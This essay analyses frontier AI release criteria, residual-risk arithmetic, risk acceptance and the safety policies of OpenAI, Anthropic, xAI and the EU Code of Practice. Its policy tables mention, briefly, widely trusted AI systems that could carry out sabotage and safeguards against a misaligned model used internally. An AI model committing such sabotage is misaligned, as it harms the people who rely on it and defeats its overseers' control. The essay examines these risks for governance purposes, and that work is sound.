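# Releasing AI systems that miss a release criterion: residual risk, disclosure and monitoring after release

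## Release criteria, residual risk and the ways a criterion can go unmet

A release criterion is a condition that a company building advanced AI systems sets for a new system to meet before release. It might be that the model cannot give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, that the filters around the model block nearly every request for such help, or just that the company has finished a particular test. Developers sometimes release a system that misses a criterion, or that they cannot show meets it. Some people think an unmet criterion rules out release, while others think the system's benefits, or the risk that rivals' systems already pose, can justify going ahead. A middle course is conditional release, in which the developer limits who can use the system, for what purposes or for how long, or commits to follow-up work, because it has not yet shown something it wanted to show.

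Most of these criteria come from policies that the companies wrote for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and finds that nine contain conditions for halting a release. California law now requires large developers to publish such a policy and follow it, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds.

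### What a criterion can be about

The simplest criterion is a limit on capability, which bars the release of any system that can do a certain dangerous thing. Meta's policy comes close to this. It places a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophic attack in a "high" band, marked "Do not release", until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate. Other developers rely more on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools of 2021. A model that reaches the threshold can still be released once the required safeguards are in place.

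The other conditions for release mostly concern safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or size of harm, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers or limiting who has access. A criterion can set how well safeguards must work. xAI's policy requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in an in-house set. OpenAI has no single figure. Its staff choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, and an advisory group then judges whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A number makes a miss easier to see, but a numerical criterion can still be lenient. Another of xAI's criteria, as METR quotes it, is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of honesty, so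 a model that is dishonest in 49 cases out of 100 would pass.

Process criteria require the developer to have completed a test, written an internal report or published a system card, which is released with a model and describes its tests, safeguards and known limits. At OpenAI, staff run a set of automated tests on every covered model before deployment and send the results to the advisory group. Meeting or missing a process criterion doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous, but without the test nobody knows how capable the model is or how well its safeguards work.

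Older safety-critical industries state their criteria in terms of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for harm, but a model's capabilities don't determine how many people will try to cause harm with it, how many will get past the safeguards and how many of those will succeed.

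### Residual risk, with numbers

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Inherent risk is the level before any safeguards, and residual risk is the level that remains with them in place. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment".

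An example with invented figures shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, and that 2% of the attempts that get past the safeguards end in harm. The calculation is:

expected harms a year = attempts × share that gets through × share of those that ends in harm

Without safeguards, 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of causing harm, would result in 20 harms a year on average. The release criterion is that the safeguards stop 99% of attempts. Ten would then get through, and the residual risk would be 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2 harms a year, or one every five years on average. In testing, the safeguards stop only 95% of attempts. Fifty would then get through, and the residual risk would be 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1.0 harm a year, which is 0.8 more than if the criterion were met.

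If 5% of attempts get through instead of the 1% the criterion allows, the residual risk is five times as high, even though a miss of four percentage points sounds small. If the attempts succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one harm within a year rises from about 18% to about 63%. The safeguards still prevent 19 of the 20 harms that would otherwise be expected, so opponents and advocates of the release could both cite accurate figures.

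A real developer can measure only one of the example's numbers, the 95%, with any accuracy. Testers attack the system and count how often it holds, though real attackers may be more patient or inventive. The 1,000 attempts are harder to measure because, after release, the developer can count only the attempts its monitoring catches, and the ones it misses matter most. The 2% is close to guesswork, since it depends on what people do offline with a model's answer. Rare and severe harms have little or no history to count, and Ziosi and colleagues note that analysts may have to rely on experts' estimates. The shortfall would be 0.08 harms a year if the 2% were really 0.2%, and 8 if it were really 20%. The example also treats every harm as equally bad, which no real assessment could do.

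Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to existing risk, which includes the risk from other developers' systems. If 30 of the 50 successful attackers would have got the same help from a rival's model, the residual risk is still 1.0 harm a year, but the marginal risk is 0.4. Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which varies between developers. Some compare a new model with their own previous one, some with competitors' models and some with an earlier state of the world.

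In its *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST advises organisations to document negative residual risks "to both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". A downstream acquirer might be a business that builds its own product on someone else's model. According to NIST, documenting these risks makes the provider fully consider the risks of deployment and will "inform end users about potential negative impacts of interacting with the system". For the invented model, the record would give its 95% result, the 99% criterion it missed, and the estimate of one harm a year with its very wide margins. However, the victims of a misused model may be neither acquirers nor users, and NIST's wording on documentation does not mention them. NIST is revising this 2023 version of the framework.

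### Four ways to miss

In the example, the system failed the test, reaching 95% when the developer wanted 99%, so the developer knows the size of the gap, at least under test conditions.

Perhaps more often, testing cannot rule out a miss. If testers make only 100 attempts and the safeguards stop every one, the true rate could still be below 99%, because safeguards that stop 97% of attempts would stop all 100 about one time in twenty. To claim 99% with the usual 95% confidence, the testers need about 300 attempts without a single failure. Capability tests have a similar weakness, since a model may score poorly only because the testers did not elicit its full ability. OpenAI therefore treats any one round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

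A developer that can't tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold can assume that it has. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit new laws, describes treating models as over a threshold when staff were "unable to rule out" that the models had reached it. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a brief for Bloomberg, reported the same approach in December 2025. The company was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk and was layering safeguards accordingly. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to settle whether a model has reached the threshold, but it needs safeguards strong enough for one that has, even though the model may not need them.

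A criterion can also go unmet because nobody tested it. The developer may have run out of time, or no good test may exist. OpenAI is still at an early stage in assessing harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, and thinks many of these risks are better handled through monitoring after release than through tests before it. If nobody had tested the invented model's safeguards, the developer would not know whether they stop 99.9% of attempts or 60%. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low, and in its framework it asks organisations to document any risks they will not or cannot measure.

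Finally, the developer can rewrite the criterion shortly before release so that the system meets it. If the company in the example lowers its requirement from 99% to 95%, there is no longer a shortfall, but the expected harm stays at 1.0 a year. OpenAI changed its release policy in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk. The new version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, and it allows the release of a model with High capability once the safeguards are sufficient. It also removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers.

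Companies can have legitimate reasons to rewrite a criterion. In its change log, OpenAI made a reasonable technical case that its earlier method was flawed. Staff had re-run capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, whereas the new approach examines each safeguard more thoroughly. Meta's policy includes a rewriting step. If a model appears to make a catastrophic attack scenario possible, Meta pauses development and investigates whether other barriers to the catastrophe remain. If they do, it updates its framework with new scenarios and repeats the assessment. Such a revision can reflect something the company has learned about the danger, but outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when it comes just before the release of a system that would have missed the old criterion.

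### Who accepts the risk

When a system misses a release criterion, someone has to fix the system, hold it back or accept the risk. Risk acceptance is the recorded decision, by someone with authority, to take a residual risk. NIST lists accepting a risk as one possible response, along with mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. Acceptance does not change the risk, so in the example there is still one expected harm per year after the decision is signed.

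OpenAI has described how it decides whether to release a model. Safety staff test the model and its safeguards and compile reports. A Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, reviews the reports and assesses the residual risk. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions for the release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The advisory group cannot block a release by withholding its view, because the leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

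This fits NIST's guidance that executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. It also means that the same company writes the criterion, measures the system against it and accepts the shortfall. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### Forms of release

The decision is seldom a plain yes or no, because a developer can make a system available in several ways.

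| Form of release | Who can use the system | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff | Full control, with little view from outside |
| Restricted access | Selected or vetted users | Filters, usage records, the power to cut off a user |
| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up, through a website or a programming interface | The same tools, but too many users to vet closely |
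| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Almost none: users can remove safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies |

The form of release changes the figures in the example. If vetting cuts the attempts from 1,000 to 100, the same safeguards, which stop 95% of attempts, leave 0.1 harms a year, below the 0.2 that the original criterion allowed. With open weights, attackers can run the model without the developer's filters. If the remaining safeguards stop only half of the 1,000 attempts, there are 10 harms a year. The developer also loses most of its post-release monitoring, which means watching a released system's use, behaviour and effects for failures and misuse. For such reasons, OpenAI counts a release of weights as a new deployment when the release makes the earlier assessment of the model out of date.

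Limiting a model to internal use prevents most misuse by outsiders, unless someone steals the model, but the risks from staff and from the model's own behavior remain. OpenAI's policy therefore requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of a system with High cyber capability. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is known about how they decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release.

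A system may miss a criterion in several of these ways in turn. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers check or update their main risk assessments at each major go/no-go decision and record which risk controls they considered and the reasons for their choices.

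## The view that an unmet criterion rules out release

On the strictest of the three views, if a system fails a release criterion, or the developer cannot show that it passes, the developer should not release it until someone has fixed it or produced better evidence. People who hold this view object to using risk acceptance to get around the criterion, for instance when executives approve a model whose safeguards stop 95% of attacks although the company had asked for 99%.

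AI developers have made some of the plainest statements of this view. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI writes that it does not deploy models with High capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized".

### The rule in three versions

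The most detailed version of this view comes from Europe. The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that it meets those duties. Outside experts drafted the Code in 2025, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake among the chairs. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

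Commitment 4 of the safety and security chapter requires a signatory to state what level of risk it will accept and then decide on release by that standard. Measure 4.1 requires a set of measurable tiers for each risk, defined by what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. The signatory must also explain why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

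The developer must then add a safety margin to allow for testers who failed to draw out the model's full ability, improvements after the assessment, and users who get round the safeguards. Suppose that a developer can accept 1% of attacks succeeding, and thinks that real attackers succeed twice as often as its own testers. Its safeguards then need to stop at least 99.5% of the testers' attacks, rather than 99%. To claim this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 600 test attacks, all of them stopped, which is twice as many as it would need for 99%.

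Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before going further. Because restriction is an option, a missed criterion does not always keep a model off the market, but the restricted release has to pass the new assessment. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout. A company that never ran the test has no basis for finding the risk acceptable, so an untested criterion rules out release just as a failed one does.

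The weak point is that the signatory writes its own criteria. It need only settle its framework two weeks before the model goes on the market, and it can revise the framework later. Each revision needs a change log that explains how and why the framework changed, and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies, receives an unredacted copy within five business days. A developer could still weaken a criterion so that a model meets it, but the AI Office would be able to see that it had. The signatory must also use its Model Report to the AI Office to justify going ahead with the release.

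OpenAI's rule depends more on judgement. The safeguards report for a model with High capability might argue that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring would stop them before the harm grew too large, or that only people the company can trust have access. The advisory group has to judge whether that is enough. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this standard "super vague" and complains that nobody can tell how much assurance would suffice. The complaint is fair, because two careful reviewers could read the same safeguards report and reach opposite conclusions without breaking the rule. The policy is stricter for the higher "Critical" threshold, where development itself must halt until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*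 (2026) disclosed that one model, Astra, may have reached that level in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's version of this rule is no longer in force. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. By 2025 Anthropic had spelled out the steps. If it could not show that a model was safely below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. If it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could use quicker substitutes, such as blocking some answers, provided they gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the model's weights if the problem was protection against theft. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

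On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that no longer implies a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) note that the company kept all its existing safeguards. They add that the old promise was less firm than many people believed, since Anthropic, like OpenAI, had a clause that let it relax its requirements if rivals did not match them.

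### Deciding before launch day

Semafor reported that an Anthropic board member described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him up before the ship reaches the Sirens, because he knows that he will want to steer towards them once he hears them. The first argument for a hard gate is similar: it commits staff to a threshold before they are tempted to ignore it. Staff who set a threshold a year ahead don't yet know which product it will delay. At launch they face a deadline and a rival's announcement after months of work, and a shortfall of four percentage points is easy to explain away.

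A fixed limit also requires those who want to go ahead to show that doing so is safe. Before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against flying below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, managers at the company overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members. The engineers did not have enough data to convince NASA that the flight was unsafe. Had 53°F been a firm limit, the managers would have needed data showing that a launch at 36°F was safe, and they had none.

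AI developers often can't show whether a model's risk is low or high. Anthropic (2026), explaining its change of policy, reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. When the evidence is this limited, the decision depends mostly on whether the developer has to show that the risk is low or others have to show that it is high.

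Some evidence suggests that a criterion that blocks release changes what a company does. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it switched on the stronger set of safeguards for the relevant models. This is the company's own account, but Anthropic gave it in the announcement that loosened the policy, when it had little reason to overstate the old one's benefits. Williams and Freund add that the promise to pause meant releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation. They expect that dropping the promise makes such releases more likely.

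### Six waivers in a row

NASA had a gate for the O-rings. In July 1985, after a flight came back with damage to a backup seal, which meant that the main seal had failed, the booster project placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that Lawrence Mulloy, the manager who imposed the constraint, then waived it six times in a row before Challenger. The senior officials who approved the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers, and the readiness review documents, several inches thick, did not mention the O-rings. The Commission also found that NASA and its contractor first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and "finally treated it as an ...".

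According to Columbia Magazine, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had a clear procedure for these decisions and consistently followed it, though she had expected the archives to show that managers knowingly broke the rules. After each flight, the engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. The shuttle kept returning, so the repairs seemed to work, and the damage came to look like a risk worth taking. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

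This reading is more worrying for people who favour a hard gate, because a company could fully follow its procedure for exceptions and still drift away from its criteria. A company also learns very little from a release that goes well. The model whose safeguards stop 95% of attacks, when the criterion was 99%, has one expected harm a year instead of 0.2. If harms occur independently, the chance of no harm in the first three months is about 78%, compared with 95% if the model had met the criterion. A first quarter without harm is likely either way, and it will make the next exception easier to grant.

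The Challenger case gives only limited support for treating criteria as gates. NASA's launch constraint failed because the person who imposed it could also waive it without having to tell the people above him. Challenger is also a single case, famous because it ended in disaster, and few people study the waivers that did no harm. The case best supports a narrower rule that whoever wants the launch should not be able to waive the constraint alone.

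### Why a warning comes last

A developer that releases a model despite an unmet criterion often offers disclosure in return, publishing the result and explaining what is still uncertain. Safety engineers rank warnings below other ways of controlling a hazard, and the EU has written that ranking into law. Article 9 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. Second, it must add mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate. Third, it must inform the organisations that will use the system and, where appropriate, train them. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, has the same order.

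The measures are ranked by how much they depend on other people. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen is safer for everyone, including people who have never heard of it. A filter protects them for as long as it works. A warning protects them only if the right person reads it, understands it and can act on it. When the risk is misuse, announcing that safeguards stop 95% of attacks does not stop the other 5%, and the reader best able to act on a published weakness may be an attacker.

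Information often fails to reach even the professionals who need it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a recruitment system that used another company's model. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describes gaps in the information the model's maker passes on, which can leave the system's provider without the evidence it needs to show that it complies with the Act.

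Article 9 is good authority that a developer cannot publish a warning in place of a fix it was able to make, but it does not support the strict view that every miss should stop a release. It covers high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models as such, the phrase "as far as technically feasible" is open to interpretation, and it allows some residual risk as long as the provider judges it acceptable.

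### Whether published gates bind

Most of the published company policies contain some condition for halting a release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how firm such commitments are. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, taken from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each policy received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and "we will" earned more than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

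The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, for the version of its policy that still promised a pause. OpenAI came second with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The results on halting and on acceptable risk matter most for the strict view. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. All of them scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Under most of these policies, therefore, an outsider could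 not tell in advance which result would stop a release, or judge afterwards whether a result should have stopped one.

Stelling and colleagues also give an example of a developer removing a release criterion. A draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability.

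The study has clear limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It grades documents, so a careless company with a detailed policy scores higher than a careful one with a thin policy. It checks whether a commitment exists, but not whether the threshold is sensible. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. But the finding about vague wording is easy to check against the policies, and it means the strict view has little evidence to draw on. Few companies have written a hard gate, so little is known about how one performs under pressure. Anthropic had one of the clearest, and rewrote it before its models reached the levels at which the requirements would have been hardest to meet.

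### The temptation to stay below the line

The main objection to a hard gate is that it gives a developer a reason not to find out, or not to admit, that a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's justifications for the 2026 change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it, and the public could have got a misleading picture of the risk. With evidence as ambiguous as the biology results, staff could have avoided the declaration without lying, by interpreting each doubtful result as below the threshold. A developer can also keep the threshold but make the required safeguards easy to meet. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to comply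 with, and said that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's record so far is better than the objection would predict. When it could not rule out that its models had crossed the biological threshold, it adopted the stronger safeguards. But those safeguards were practical to adopt. The higher levels might have required protection against the most capable state hackers, which RAND, in a report Anthropic cites, describes as "currently not possible". Nobody knows how the company would have interpreted an ambiguous test if the result could have led to a pause of months or years.

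Defenders of a hard limit reply that the problem is developers assessing their own work, and that removing the limit doesn't fix it. A company without one still has commercial reasons to describe its risks as small. Williams and Freund on balance prefer Anthropic's new candour to promises it wouldn't keep, but they concede that under the new policy the company "will effectively be grading its own homework".

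The remedy, on this view, is to have outsiders do the measuring and to make the limit a legal duty. The Code of Practice has some of both. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and usually cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Act's binding duties back the Code. A company would then find it harder to overlook a crossed threshold, because someone with no stake in the launch could report it. A rule that treats a threshold as crossed unless proven otherwise also helps, because the safeguards then apply without a declaration from the developer.

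A legal duty to follow one's own policy can backfire, though, by encouraging companies to write vaguer policies. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine is small compared with what a long delay to a flagship model could cost, and a company can avoid even the fine by making its policy vaguer. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set or approve the limit, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The Code does not require either. The AI Office can read a signatory's criteria and the reasons for them, but the signatory writes both.

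## The view that benefits or rivals' risks can justify release

Some developers and safety researchers think a missed criterion should not automatically rule out release, because a criterion is only a proxy for harm and the system may still do more good than damage. They argue for release by weighing the system's benefits against its residual risk, or by comparing the release with a world in which rivals release similar systems anyway. These two arguments need different evidence.

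### Weighing benefits against residual risk

Medical-device makers routinely weigh benefits against risks, because a heart valve that sometimes fails can still save many more patients than it harms. ISO 14971 limits when they may argue this way. A manufacturer first writes down how much risk it will accept, then reduces the risk. If the remaining risk still fails the criterion, the manufacturer may gather data and literature to judge whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk, but only if further reduction is not practicable. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, it stays unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or narrows its intended use.

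The invented model from earlier has safeguards that stop 95% of attacks, but the criterion was 99%. If three more months of work on the filters would close the gap, further risk reduction is practicable, so under ISO 14971 the developer would never get to weigh the model's benefits against its remaining risk.

That order keeps the developer from mistakenly weighing the model's whole value against the risk. The alternative to releasing the model today is releasing it in three months, so waiting gives up three months of benefits and avoids three months of residual risk. At one expected harm a year, that risk comes to 0.25 expected harms. A very useful model might still justify immediate release, but the developer can't count the later years of benefits, which the model would provide either way.

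The comparison with medicine is limited. A patient with a new heart valve both bears the risk and gets the benefit, usually on a doctor's advice and after trials that measured both. The benefits of a general-purpose AI model are spread across millions of people, and developers can measure few of those benefits before launch. The victims of misuse may never have used the model. Anthropic's policy now requires it to explain in each Risk Report, its periodic assessment of its models, whether the benefits justify the risks, but it does not have to show first that further risk reduction was impracticable.

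The US military standard MIL-STD-882E addresses a different problem, which is that the person accepting a risk may be too junior or too close to the project. Staff rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a risk level. A separate Defense Department instruction specifies who has to sign off at each level.

| Risk level | Who can accept the risk |
|---|---|
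| High | The component acquisition executive, the senior official for buying equipment in a military service |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Medium or low | The manager of the individual programme |

For a high or serious risk, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree. The signature must come before the hazard can reach people or equipment.

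If each of the invented model's harms were a death, they would be catastrophic under the standard. On the standard's example scale, a probability of 10% or more over a system's life is "frequent", and a frequent catastrophic hazard is a high risk, which the most senior official must sign for. The model has a 63% chance of causing at least one harm within a year. That chance would still be 18% if the model had met the 99% criterion, so the official would have to sign in either case.

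AI developers don't decide who must accept a risk by its size in this way. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate accepts the residual risk, whatever its size. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the Risk Report and any resulting release plans. The board has to approve the report only when an argument about rivals plays a major part in the decision. If the company justified a much larger risk by benefits alone, only the two executives would have to approve the report.

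### If others release anyway

Anthropic bases its argument about rivals on the total risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

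Suppose two companies each plan to release the invented model. Fifty attackers a year would get past either company's safeguards, and all of them would switch to the other company's model if one were unavailable. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, but together the releases cause one expected harm a year that would not happen if both companies held back. Neither company can prevent that harm alone, so the calculation supports an agreement to hold back at least as well as it supports two releases.

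The risk can also grow as more developers release models. If AI models already cause 10 expected harms a year, and five developers in turn each add 10% to the risk at that point, the total rises to about 16 expected harms a year.

| Developer | Harms a year before release | Harms added | Harms a year after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.00 | 1.00 | 11.00 |
| Second | 11.00 | 1.10 | 12.10 |
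| Third | 12.10 | 1.21 | 13.31 |
| Fourth | 13.31 | 1.33 | 14.64 |
| Fifth | 14.64 | 1.46 | 16.11 |

Each of the five developers truthfully reports a 10% increase, but the total risk has risen by 61%. If all five then release another model on the same terms, the risk reaches about 2.6 times its starting level. Measuring every release against the original 10 harms would reveal the problem at the second release, which brings the total increase to 21%. For the first five releases to raise the risk by no more than 10% in total, each developer could add only about 1.9%.

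### What would have to be true

The argument justifies a particular release only if attackers would switch to a rival's model when the developer holds its own back. In the earlier example, 30 of the 50 successful attackers could have got the same help elsewhere, which cut the marginal risk from 1.0 harm a year to 0.4. If only 10 of them would switch, the marginal risk is 0.8. Some attackers may not switch because they don't know about the alternative or lack the skill to download a model and run it themselves.

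The rival's system also has to be about as capable. Suppose all 30 would switch, but each of them has a 0.5% chance of causing harm with the rival's model instead of 2%. Without the release, they would cause 0.15 harms a year, so the release adds 0.85.

Finally, the argument assumes that releasing the model does not change the baseline. If the rival responds by weakening its safeguards, and 30 more attackers a year get past them, each with a 2% chance of causing harm, that adds 0.6 expected harms a year. The marginal risk is then back to 1.0, even if the original 30 would all have switched to an equally capable model. A developer is unlikely to count this effect, because it happens after the decision and on someone else's system.

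The argument is strongest when an equally capable open-weight model is already in wide use, because nobody can recall the copies and outsiders can test what the model does. The argument is much weaker when a developer only expects a rival to release something similar soon. Every company in a close race can make that prediction about the others, and each release makes similar releases by rivals more likely.

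### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows a limited version of this reasoning. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information that supports this claim.

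The requirement to remain more protective prevents OpenAI's safeguards from becoming weaker than the rival's, but it is easy to satisfy when the rival is careless. If the rival's safeguards stop 90% of attacks, OpenAI could go from stopping 99% to stopping 91% and still meet the requirement, though nine times as many attacks would get through. The condition on overall risk ought to rule that out, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

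OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 appears to supplement the 2025 framework rather than replace it, so the clause probably still applies.

### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause and gave the argument about rivals a much larger role. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. The company sets out both its plans and its industry recommendations for four thresholds.

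| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security that can withstand state hackers |
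| Widely trusted systems that could carry out sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or greatly speeding up research | Log and analyse critical development work, run security projects, test alignment and publish the findings | A strong argument covering state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

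Anthropic expects to meet some of the recommendations anyway but does not guarantee it. If it follows its own plan and falls short of a recommendation, the policy does not automatically stop the release.

Anthropic can then defend the release with what it calls marginal risk analysis, an argument that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". When the risk across the industry is high and the company relies partly on this argument, it has to compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe any benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

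These procedures make the argument harder to use casually, but they don't set a fixed baseline. Both companies do set one when they define dangerous capabilities. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for known biological or chemical weapons, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new weapons. Neither company sets a date for the comparison with rivals, so the 61% problem remains.

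Anthropic does promise to delay in some situations. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their overall level of protection. If only one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises only a significant effort to catch up. It does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation that led it to rewrite the policy.

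Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. It explained in April that version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.4 reworked the threshold for automated research.

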